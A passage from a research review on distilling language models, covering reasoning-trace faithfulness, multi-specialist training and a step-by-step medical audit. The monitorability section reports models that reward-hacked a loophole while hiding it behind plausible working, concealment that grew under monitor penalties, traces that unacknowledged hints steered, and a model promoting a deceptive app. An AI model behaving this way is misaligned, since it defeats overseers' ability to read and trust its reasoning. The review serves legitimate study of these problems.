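| Rewards and a JSON record from one agent | 37.1% | 42.9% |
| Rewards and a JSON record from several agents | 39.4% | 44.4% |

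With free text, students did no better than with rewards alone, and adding agents made them slightly worse. The JSON format raised accuracy by 7.0 and 5.6 points with one agent, and using several agents added a further 2.3 and 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the formats to style. However, the records also summarize much longer runs and have been checked, so cleaner content may explain part of the difference. A rival method, SDAR, gives the teacher written skills instead of records, and it reached 37.6% and 43.0% without a proprietary search team. Each figure comes from one training run.

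The weight on the distillation loss also affected how much reasoning the student wrote. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight from 0.05 to 0.1, the 4B student's average response fell from 135 tokens to about 42, while its searches rose to the maximum of three per question. Accuracy improved slightly on some single-fact questions, but it fell from 45.7% to 38.4% on one benchmark whose questions require linking facts. A reader of those responses would see what the student had retrieved but very little about how it used that material to reach the answer.

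Even with the better setting, the student doesn't produce a record of its own. The grounding facts and the admission of doubt are part of the training material. A student that learns from a better-informed copy of itself may sound more certain than its own evidence justifies, and exact-match scoring would not reveal this.

### Smaller students with a single teacher

In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested how much tool use helps when there is only one teacher, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained some students on the teacher's written reasoning and others on runs that alternate between a thought, a short program that can call a search function, and the program's output. Both groups trained on the same 1,000 factual and 2,000 mathematical questions, and a filter removed runs with wrong answers.

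The teacher scored 69.2% on competition mathematics when it worked as an agent with tools, compared with 79.2% when it only reasoned step by step. As an agent, it tended to start calculating before working out what the problem required. The first-thought prefix corrects this by taking the first step of the teacher's ordinary reasoning and having the agent continue from there. The student is trained on the resulting runs and doesn't need the prefix when it solves problems itself.

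The other technique, self-consistent action generation, helps the student after training. At each step the student writes eight candidates, each a thought and a program. The system runs the programs, discards those that fail and picks one that gives the most common output.

The table gives average accuracy on four factual and four mathematical benchmarks. The column for reasoning with retrieval covers students that received a fixed set of documents with each question.

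| Student | Reasoning only | Reasoning with retrieval | Tool use | Tool use and prefix | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| 1.5B | 21.2% | 24.6% | 28.0% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| 3B | 27.7% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 34.4% | 36.6% |
| 7B | 33.5% | 32.1% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.6% |

Tool use alone beat both kinds of reasoning at every size. With both techniques, the 3B student also beat the 7B student that had learned only to reason, though it generated eight candidates per step. But on the competition problems used in training, the 7B reasoning student scored higher (72.6%) than the best 7B tool user (67.8%). Kang and colleagues found that some problems, such as those that depend on properties of trigonometric functions, need analysis that is hard to do with a program.

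Smaller students searched less and often relied on the first document they retrieved, even when it lacked the information they needed. The first-thought prefix reduced searching further, possibly because it encourages a student to state facts from memory before looking anything up. A run can therefore contain a search, a relevant-looking page and a correct answer that didn't come from that page.

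### Checking a student that uses tools

A tool's result is evidence only if the system that runs the tool keeps its own log, because a student could write text that looks like a search result. The log shows whether the search took place and what it returned. In their survey of agent distillation, Luo and colleagues also include changes to the environment in an agent's trace, since the agent's actions may change files or settings in ways that the tool's reply doesn't mention. A reviewer of a coding agent would then compare the files before and after each step instead of relying on the agent's description.

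This still leaves the student's choices to check. Suppose a student solves the pens problem by running a program that computes 3 × 12 − 5. The program will evaluate that expression correctly and print 31. If the student writes 3 + 12 − 5 instead, the program will run just as well and print 10. Using a program would prevent C's error of "3 × 12 = 35", since the computer does the multiplication, but not B's error of adding instead of multiplying. Self-consistent action generation doesn't rule out B's error either, because most of the eight programs may share the wrong formula.

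Formal checkers give stronger guarantees within a narrower scope. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), the student chooses which of 21 agents should act next on a planning problem written in a formal language. A training run counts only if a separate compiler and validator confirm that it produced a valid plan, without relying on a model's judgment. A proof checker does the same for a mathematical proof. In both cases, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the user had in mind.

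Search provides no such certificate, so a reader has to judge whether the query was sensible, whether the source is reliable and whether the passage supports the claim. *Chain-of-Agents*, Liu and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues score final answers, although Kang and colleagues also count failed programs and searches. A more direct test would give the student the same questions before and after distillation and measure how often the retrieved passages support its answers. Accuracy could rise while this rate fell, for example if the student learned more facts and read the pages less carefully.

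### Combining specialists token by token

Agents can also divide the work by subject. A developer trains separate copies of one model in mathematics, programming and other fields, and then combines these specialists into a single student through on-policy distillation. The specialists never exchange messages. In the usual version, each question x carries a subject label d(x). The student writes a response y, and the loss is

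L = average over positions t of KL( student's next-token probabilities ‖ those of the specialist for d(x) )

The label assigns each whole response to one specialist. Training therefore uses several teachers but only one per response, so the student has no disagreement between teachers to learn from.

A single label is awkward for a question that requires a derivation, a program and a particular output format. TrustMOPD, the method that Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, propose, needs no labels. It lets every specialist k contribute at every token, with a weight wₖ:

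L = average over positions t of Σₖ wₖ KL( student's next-token probabilities ‖ those of specialist k )

The weights depend on how far each specialist has moved from the model they all started as. For every possible next token v, the method computes log[qₖ(v)/q_start(v)], where qₖ and q_start are the probabilities under the specialist and the starting model. It subtracts the average over the vocabulary and takes the square root of the sum of squares, which gives a displacement ρₖ. Then

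rₖ = ρₖ / μₖ

wₖ = rₖ^γ / Σⱼ rⱼ^γ

where μₖ is the specialist's average displacement on a sample of questions, and γ, set to 7, sharpens the differences. Dividing by μₖ is necessary because some specialists have moved further on everything. On mathematics questions, the programming specialist had an average displacement of 6.33 and the mathematics specialist only 4.08. If their usual displacements were 6.33 and 3.4, their scores would be 1.0 and 1.2, and the mathematics specialist would get about 78% of the weight the two share.

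Sun and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter student and specialist teachers in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The table averages the three subjects over five training runs. The mixed training set includes questions that combine two subjects.

| Training | Single-subject questions | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.89% | 24.89% |
| Equal weights | 27.95% | 27.65% |
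| One specialist, chosen by label | 30.18% | |
| TrustMOPD | 30.04% | 30.41% |
| *The matching specialist answers each test* | 30.52% | 30.52% |

The student nearly matched the specialists in each subject without needing labels. Varying the weights within a response made almost no difference on single-subject questions but added 0.92 points on the mixed set. In one response, the mathematics specialist had the most influence around the numbers in a calculation, and the instruction specialist had the most influence on the closing explanation and the answer's format.

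Displacement is an indirect measure of reliability, because it measures how strongly training changed a specialist's preferences at a given point in the text, whatever the direction of the change. Sun and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained specialist, displacement is proportional to how much the choice of next token matters for that specialist's expected reward. But a real specialist that picked up a bad habit in training could also have a large displacement where that habit appears, and would then get more weight where it is wrong.

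Specialists that differ greatly from the student are harder to combine. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists with extensive fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Ordinary distillation from all six recovered only 30.0% of their average advantage over the student and made the student worse at business tasks that require tools. Fine-tuning the student on the specialists' correct responses recovered 10.7%.

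Liang and colleagues' remedy starts from an average of the weights of the student and all the specialists, which makes the student's likely next tokens overlap more with the specialists'. Training concentrates on questions that a specialist gets right and the original student gets wrong, and a frozen copy of the averaged model acts as another teacher to prevent forgetting. Each teacher also counts equally in the loss. Otherwise, the general reasoning specialist would have five times the influence per question of the perception specialist, because its questions draw responses of about 5,500 tokens, compared with about 1,100.

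After a short final training stage for abilities that still lagged, the student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' advantage, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. These percentages make a small difference look large. The specialists averaged only 3.57 points more than the original student (73.67 versus 70.10), so the improvement over the earlier method was 0.62 points. Four of the six subjects were tested only on the company's private benchmarks.

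### Models trained by several specialists

Developers already use this kind of training for large models. According to *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, seven specialists taught the final version. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, so the system keeps one on the processors at a time and swaps in the others as needed. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists five, for software engineering, general agent tasks, terminal use, web programming and general knowledge. Liang and colleagues also cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek and NVIDIA, and Sun and colleagues cite one from Xiaomi.

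*Motif 3* and Solar Open 2 differ in how much information passes from teacher to student. For each token the student writes, *Motif 3* uses only the specialist's probability for that token. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.1, training makes the student less likely to write it but doesn't show which token the specialist rates as more likely. Solar Open 2's training compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which supplies that information but takes more computing resources.

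Both the Solar and KAT-Coder reports note that this form of KL draws the student towards continuations in which the teacher is confident. When a student can't match the whole distribution, its loss is lower if it concentrates on one of the teacher's common continuations than if it spreads across all of them. A specialist that alternates between two methods may therefore produce a student that nearly always uses one, and a reader who samples several of the student's answers would see less of the teacher's uncertainty.

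None of these objectives tests whether a step is true. *Motif 3* stops grading final answers during this stage, and Solar Open 2 trains the student only to match the specialist's probabilities. If a specialist learned to skip a step in a derivation and still reach the right answer, the student would learn to skip it too. Sun and colleagues and Liang and colleagues evaluate their students with benchmark scores, which would not show the missing step.

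## Controlled tests of whether the reasoning text matters

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it by changing the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer. They can alter the traces in the training data, which shows what a student needs to learn from, or alter a trained student's own trace while it is answering, which shows what the student uses. Most of the experiments below have one teacher. A few compare several teachers, but each taught its own students, and no student learned from a multi-agent discussion.

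### Wrong steps with right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares students trained on correct traces, incorrect traces, and answers without any trace. To make the traces checkable by a program, the researchers used questions that come with a text containing the answer, and divided each question into two steps, classifying it and then finding the relevant facts. One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the sentence about his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes a sentence about some other job. Both training examples end with the correct answer, the museum.

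The question sets were CoTemp QA (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reading puzzles). In the last two columns, the first figure is for students trained on correct traces and the second for students trained on incorrect ones.

| Question set and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Classification step right | Facts step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
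| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% | 47.1% / 20.4% | 79.0% / 56.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 39.1% / 18.8% | 79.4% / 73.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% / 21.6% | 81.2% / 75.5% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% | 60.4% / 6.9% | 40.6% / 52.5% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% | 59.9% / 20.0% | 21.4% / 43.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 60.6% / 17.8% | 24.7% / 0% |
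| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% | 61.7% / 3.5% | 24.7% / 0% |

Students gave better answers when trained on correct traces than on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including both on MARCO. Incorrect traces worked clearly better for the two smaller students on CoTemp, but their lead with Qwen on bAbI was only three questions out of 376. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, so the students mostly did not need these short traces to answer well.

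Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the layout of a trace and ignore its meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, since such students should do about equally well with either kind of trace, and some of the gaps are large. Oddly, students trained on the wrong facts still found the right ones in the facts step for most CoTemp questions, and they did better at this step on MARCO than students trained on the right facts. The scoring of that step may be lenient. The classification scores are easier to interpret, and they show that the students did learn to make the errors in their training data.

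Training on correct steps did not guarantee that the student produced correct steps either. On bAbI, students trained on correct traces got 94% of the answers right, but apparently only about 23% of the questions had both a correct trace and a correct answer. The paper's abstract similarly reports that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. Read literally, this is the share of all problems where the student got both right, not the chance that an answer is right when its trace is right, which would be higher. The paper does not break the 28% down by student or question set.

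A statistical test found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers. However, the paper reports this test only for students trained to write incorrect traces before correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about students trained on correct traces.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for CoTemp questions. Each person saw five examples of one type: traces from DeepSeek-R1 (a large reasoning model), summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote from them, or the correct rule-based traces. Participants rated how well the reasoning helped them understand the answer on a five-point scale. R1's traces scored 3.3, the summaries 4.5 and the rule-based traces 4.9. R1's traces also scored 4.7 for mental effort, compared with 2.3 for the rule-based ones. Yet training on R1's traces produced the most accurate students in all but one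 case, and training on the rule-based traces produced the least accurate.

The ratings measure how easy a trace is to follow, not whether a reader can find a mistake in it. Nobody rated the incorrect rule-based traces. They have the same short layout as the correct ones, so they might have seemed just as clear.

### Explanations placed after the answer

In an earlier experiment, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) separated the benefit of training on a teacher's explanations from the benefit of writing an explanation before answering. For *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, they placed the teacher's explanation either before or after the answer in each training example. A student trained to answer first can't use the explanation it writes to reach its answer, and a user can stop it before it writes one. The teacher was Mistral-7B, and the students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and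 Gemma-2B. The table shows results averaged over the three students and three sets of commonsense questions.

| Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 72.0% |

Explanations helped the student more when they came after the answer than before it, and they still worked there with their words in random order. A few key words, chosen by how strongly they influenced a model's answer, worked as well as the full text. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the explanations supply useful words that connect the question to the answer. When the explanation came first, shuffling it cut accuracy by more than half, because the student had to answer after writing nonsense. Shuffling did no harm only when the explanation followed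 the answer, a condition people sometimes leave out when they cite this paper.

All these tests used questions similar to the training questions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, also tested students on a different set. They trained four students on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from supplied passages, and tested them on MuSiQue and on 2Wiki, a similar benchmark with different questions and passages. The original traces were the student's own correct attempts. The revised traces came from REDIST, a procedure in which a larger model edits the student's drafts. These are averages over the four students:

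| Training material | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 47.6% |
| Answers only | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Original traces and answers | 40.0% | 53.9% |
| Revised traces and answers (REDIST) | 58.3% | 66.5% |

Training on answers alone worked better than training on the original traces on MuSiQue, but on 2Wiki it made the students worse than they were before training. Another experiment, with Qwen3-8B, kept the revised traces in the training examples but trained the student only on the answer tokens. Accuracy barely changed on MuSiQue, from 58.4% to 57.3%, but fell from 68.6% to 41.7% on 2Wiki. Learning to write the reasoning therefore seems to help with unfamiliar questions, which Bhambri and colleagues did not test.

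### Long mathematical traces

The results are different for mathematics, where a trace may run to thousands of words and include failed attempts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 correct traces from one teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. They altered the traces in various ways and trained a separate copy of the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version. This student is much larger than most in this field. The table gives each copy's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

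| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced through insertion from other traces | 44.5% |

Wrong numbers in the traces hurt the student surprisingly little, but missing or out-of-order steps hurt it more. A student this strong probably learned arithmetic well before this training, so it can learn a method from a trace without copying the arithmetic errors. Agent C's "3 × 12 = 35" might therefore do this student little harm. The differences between the milder alterations are uncertain because one benchmark has only 30 questions. Three of those questions account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong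 answers.

Deleting the steps left a complete, tidy solution in every example, but training on these solutions made the model worse than no training. The model evidently needed to learn the failed attempts and corrections too. The reasoning text may therefore be necessary for this kind of problem, whereas a two-sentence trace about an employer is not. This is the main reply to Bhambri and colleagues, who also limit their findings to questions with a supplied text. But Li, Cao and colleagues scored only the students' final answers, so their experiment does not show whether the students' own steps were true.

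Rewriting a trace in fewer words does less harm than removing it. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two teachers each write about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models then rewrote the traces at 9 to 21% of their original length. The table shows results for students of the Qwen teacher, trained by updating a small set of added weights. The tests cover mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, and most are multiple-choice.

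| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama-70B | Shortened by Ministral-14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Full traces worked best for every student and both teachers. Shortened traces usually worked better than full traces cut off at the same length, so it matters which parts of a trace are kept.

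Truncating reasoning traces can do more harm than removing them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students that operate websites completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning, 33.6% with the reasoning removed, and 26.8% with each block of reasoning cut to 250 characters. The students trained on truncated reasoning may have done worst because they learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

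A rewritten trace is quicker to read, but it is a second model's account of the first model's work. The rewriting models received the question, the trace and the correct answer, with instructions to keep the essential steps. They could have hidden a gap in the reasoning or dropped a failed attempt that explained a later choice. Griot and colleagues did not check the shortened traces for either problem.

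### Explanations written toward a known answer

When a teacher model can't solve a problem, researchers often show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. *STaR* did this for questions its model had missed. The resulting text always passes the answer filter.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of training on reasoning traces written with the answer in view. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, once without seeing the answers and once with each answer shown and a request to reach it. The researchers kept only the traces that reached correct answers and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the model scored 95.2% before training, 95.1% after training on traces written without the answers, and 78.9%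 after training on traces written with them. On 60 harder competition problems, the two trained copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

Telling the model to derive the answer first lowered the student's score more than showing the model the answer did. The student scored 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer and gave this instruction, compared with 93.7% and 94.3% for two neutral prompts that also showed the answer. Trace length did not cause the drop, since traces written without the answer and cut to the same length gave 95.0%.

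In the harmful traces, the model often stated the answer near the start and then argued for it. Lee and colleagues trained one student on the 438 traces that gave the answer in their first fifth, and it scored 64.2%. A student trained on traces for the same problems written without the answer scored 94.0%. Deleting the line that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of a typical trace, raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

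The student also learned to state its answer early. On new problems, without being shown the answer, it stated its answer in the first fifth of the trace 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. Part of this gap is because its traces are longer. A trace that gives the answer early is more likely to be a defence of that answer than a record of how the student found it, though an early answer alone doesn't prove this.

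The harm also appeared in programming and when teachers from two other model families each taught Qwen3-8B. Its size varied a good deal between models. When each model trained on its own traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a student of DeepSeek-R1, lost 7.3 points, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost only 1.2. There was no loss on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which again suggests that the reasoning text matters most when the student has to work out an answer.

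REDIST, by contrast, benefits from showing the larger model the correct answer, which it uses to repair the student's wrong drafts. Without these repairs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 2Wiki fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. Li, Shi and colleagues instruct the larger model to check each repair against the supplied passages, so it doesn't have to work from the answer alone. FAR also improved its students with new solutions whose writer had seen a correct solution, but that writer had the full derivation, not just the final answer.

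Discussion falls somewhere between these cases. In the pens example, B wrote its second attempt after reading A's answer and working. If B used the working, its text may teach a student as well as A's does. If B adopted 31 and then justified it, the text might do the kind of harm that Lee and colleagues found, though they did not test discussions.

### Cutting or corrupting the student's own trace

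A researcher can interrupt a trained student's trace and ask for an answer immediately. If that answer matches the one the student gives when allowed to finish, the remaining text may not have been necessary. Asking at several points in the trace also shows when the student settles on an answer. These tests don't show whether the steps are true, which is the subject of the medical audit in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026).

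In another test, researchers insert an error into the student's reasoning and let it continue. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserts two kinds of step, one that continues the reasoning with a mistake and one that wrongly revises an earlier step. Suppose a student has written "3 × 12 = 36" for the pens problem and a researcher changes the 36 to 35. If the student then answers 30, it used the altered step. If it writes that 35 is wrong and then answers 31, a reader can follow the correction. If it answers 31 without comment, the answer came from something other than the written step.

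In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the interruption test to three R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's traces. They compared each model's answers before and after reasoning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The R1-Distill models changed their answer 65% of the time. Ordinary instruction-tuned models, including one closely related to one of the students, did so 25% of the time, and two large reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did so 24% of the time. The study did not test R1 itself, so it does not directly compare the students with their teacher.

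The distilled students thus depend on their traces more than the other models do. This may be partly because they are bad at answering without one. They were much less certain before reasoning, and a model that first guessed at random among four options would change its answer about three quarters of the time after reasoning. Their final accuracy was often no better than that of instruction-tuned models that rarely changed their answers. The students' confidence in the final answer tended to jump near the end of the trace, often at the last step, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues take as a sign that the whole trace was necessary.

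*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting the last part of a trace affected answers less than inserting a wrong value, especially in R1-Distill models. Smaller models relied more on the last part than larger ones did. The paper suggests that R1-Distill models may continue the reasoning internally. A simpler possibility is that the remaining text already contains the answer. In the traces that Lee and colleagues' model wrote without seeing the answer, the correct answer typically first appeared a little over halfway through.

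Training can also change the result of an interruption test. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to give the same answers from the first part of a trace as it would from the whole. Such a model should still answer well when interrupted, but that wouldn't show that the full trace was unnecessary before this training. The model may have learned to do the missing steps without writing them, which would leave a reader with less to check.

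### Planting a hint

A hint test changes the question instead of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added either a sentence saying a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or hidden-looking data marking that option as the answer. When the model switched to the suggested option, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint as a reason. Merely mentioning the professor did not count.

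In some R1-Distill models, the reasoning trace gradually led the model towards the answer suggested by a hint, without ever acknowledging the hint. An interruption test would show that these traces affected the answer, even though they left out the reason for it. On hard science questions, by contrast, the reasoning model QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint, but its confidence was high from the start and hardly changed as it wrote. A student can therefore pass an interruption test but fail a test of whether it acknowledges hints, or the reverse.

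Reasoning models write a long trace and then a shorter answer text for the user, and they often acknowledge hints only in the trace. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answer texts, and for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reading only the answer text would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model acknowledges a misleading hint in its trace. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged it in neither the trace nor the answer text.

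This could affect distillation, although neither paper trains students. If the training examples contain only a teacher's answer texts, they leave out most acknowledgements of this kind.

Acknowledgement rates are hard to compare across papers. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but warns that the earlier test used different questions, different hints and a different method of judging an acknowledgement. No result here shows whether R1's students acknowledge hints more or less often than R1 does under the same conditions.

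### Training for monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a reader, usually another language model, can detect a certain behaviour from a trace. It is a narrower aim than faithfulness. A trace might let a monitor detect that a program cheats on its tests without accurately describing how the model wrote the program.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trace can help a monitor only if it contains information about the output beyond what the question gives. This condition is not sufficient. For example, a trace that specifies a program's variable names contains information about the output but doesn't help a monitor judge whether the program cheats.

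They turn this condition into a reward. For a question x, a trace z and an output o, the reward is based on

log P(o | z, x) − log[ average of P(o | z′, x) over the traces z′ sampled for the same question ]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average after the sampled traces, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. The value is zero when the output is equally likely after every trace.

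The experiments used reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole. In one, any negative number counted as correct on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write plausible working and then give a negative number. It did this even without a penalty for suspicious traces, and penalising traces that a monitor flagged made the concealment worse. Adding the new reward kept the monitor accurate on the mathematics and programming tasks and reduced cheating. A model distilled from DeepSeek gave similar results in programming.

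Another model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (how completely they explained the output). Legibility was close to 4 under every reward. In programming, coverage was 1.7 with the monitor's penalty alone and 2.6 with the new reward added. The concealing traces were as easy to read as the others but left more out. The readers' ratings in Bhambri and colleagues' study could not have shown this difference.

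A model could also try to earn the reward by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer easy to predict. The share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, although a judge model found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1%.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, train models to explain how added information or pressure affected their answers. They first address a problem of measurement. A model under pressure to deceive might have deceived anyway, so a monitor that blames the pressure may be wrong. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the behaviour without and with the pressure, with p₁ the larger, and let d be the share of cases under pressure in which the monitor detects its influence. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁,

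max(0, (d + R − 1)/R) ≤ detection rate for behaviour the pressure caused ≤ min(1, d/R)

If the behaviour occurs 20% of the time without pressure and 80% with it, R is 0.75. A monitor that detects the influence in 60% of cases catches between 47% and 80% of the behaviour the pressure caused. Earlier work reported only the upper figure.

Two of the three training methods use distillation, with a model teaching a copy of itself. The teacher copy gets private instructions to describe the role of the pressure. In one method the student copies the teacher's traces, and in the other the teacher scores the student's own text, as in on-policy distillation. The third method uses rewards from a judge model. Each score below is the lower bound on detection multiplied by the share of behaviour-free responses that the monitor correctly clears, averaged over three monitors on a scale of 0 to 100.

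| Model | Before training | Copied traces | Rewards | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.0 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.6 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 37.5 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 41.9 |

All three methods improved results on average, though results got worse on some tasks. The amount of training differed between methods, so the table is not a fair comparison of them.

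A model can disclose more without behaving better. The reward method gives 4 points when a model yields to the pressure and says so in its trace, and none when it neither yields nor says so, so it may teach a model to yield openly. In one example, a product manager has to promote a VPN app that secretly collects user data. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive anyone, but then promoted the app's privacy. After training, it still promoted the app's privacy, but wrote that it was doing so for the sake of downloads.

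Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to hide their reasons, and they caution that higher scores don't establish greater faithfulness. They also trained each model on its own traces or on those of a copy. A smaller student trained on such a model's traces might learn to disclose its reasons too, or might copy the phrases used for disclosure on questions where they don't apply.

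## Checking the student's reasoning step by step

A trace can contain false statements even if it influences the answer and shows what influenced that answer. Finding those statements requires checking the steps one by one, which most papers on distillation don't do. In the most thorough check so far, which examined a student with one teacher, the student's answers improved while its steps got worse.

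### A medical audit

Jiang, Peng and colleagues checked a student model's reasoning step by step in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. Their teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two reasoning traces for each of 10,178 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. They trained the student, Qwen3-8B, on these traces, all of which ended in the correct answer.

The researchers then collected one trace from the student for each of 1,273 test questions, both before and after training. They split each trace into steps and gave each step separately to a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question, the options and the correct answer. They told the judge to ignore tone and decide only whether the medical content was wrong. The judge never received the whole trace, so a plausible overall argument could not lead it to accept a false step.

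| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Accuracy, vote over 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps per trace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct steps per trace | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The percentages of wrong steps leave out the 4 to 9% that the judge marked as uncertain. The last two rows, which follow from the published counts, show that the error rate rose because the student wrote about a third more wrong steps and far fewer correct ones. A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is false, so the table doesn't mean that half of the student's medical claims were false.

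In one example, the student chose the correct option, D, both before and after training. In the step about option C, the untrained student described the physiology correctly, but the trained student mistook an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it. Someone studying for the exam could learn a false fact from the trained student's trace, even though its final answer is correct.

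### Checks on the judge

Two clinicians labelled the same 450 steps, 150 each from the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher, without knowing which model had written them. After weighting to match the full set of steps, the student's error rate rose by about 13 points with training according to both clinicians, from 22.8% to 35.8% for one and from 23.7% to 36.6% for the other. The teacher's error rates were 4.4% and 8.3%. The clinicians classed most of the errors as medically false or clinically critical. They flagged fewer steps than Kimi did, so Kimi's absolute rates are probably too high.

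Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the judge was reacting to something other than errors. When Kimi judged the steps from the first 500 questions without seeing the correct answer, the error rate still rose from 28.8% for the untrained student to 46.2% for the trained one. Rewriting the untrained student's steps as prose and the trained student's as a numbered outline gave rates of 26.1% and 47.7%. Cutting all the traces into chunks of sentences raised the rates to 60.1% and 77.5%, because each chunk contained more claims. The absolute rate therefore depends heavily on how the traces are divided into steps, but the trained student's rate was higher in every test.

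Two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, provide weaker support. They left more than half of the steps undecided. Among the steps they did decide, the share marked wrong rose after training from 9.7% to 17.3% for GLM and from 18.2% to 26.0% for Hunyuan. But Hunyuan marked fewer steps wrong after training (217, down from 264). Its rate rose because it marked only about half as many steps correct as before. The clinicians' labels are better evidence that Kimi's result is real.

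### Why an answer filter lets errors through

Filtering this student's traces by answer would still leave many false medical statements in the data if they were used to train another model. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Among all the trained student's traces with correct answers, 40.5% of steps were wrong, compared with 30.6% across all the untrained student's traces, including those with wrong answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the same weakness of answer filtering in mathematical training data.

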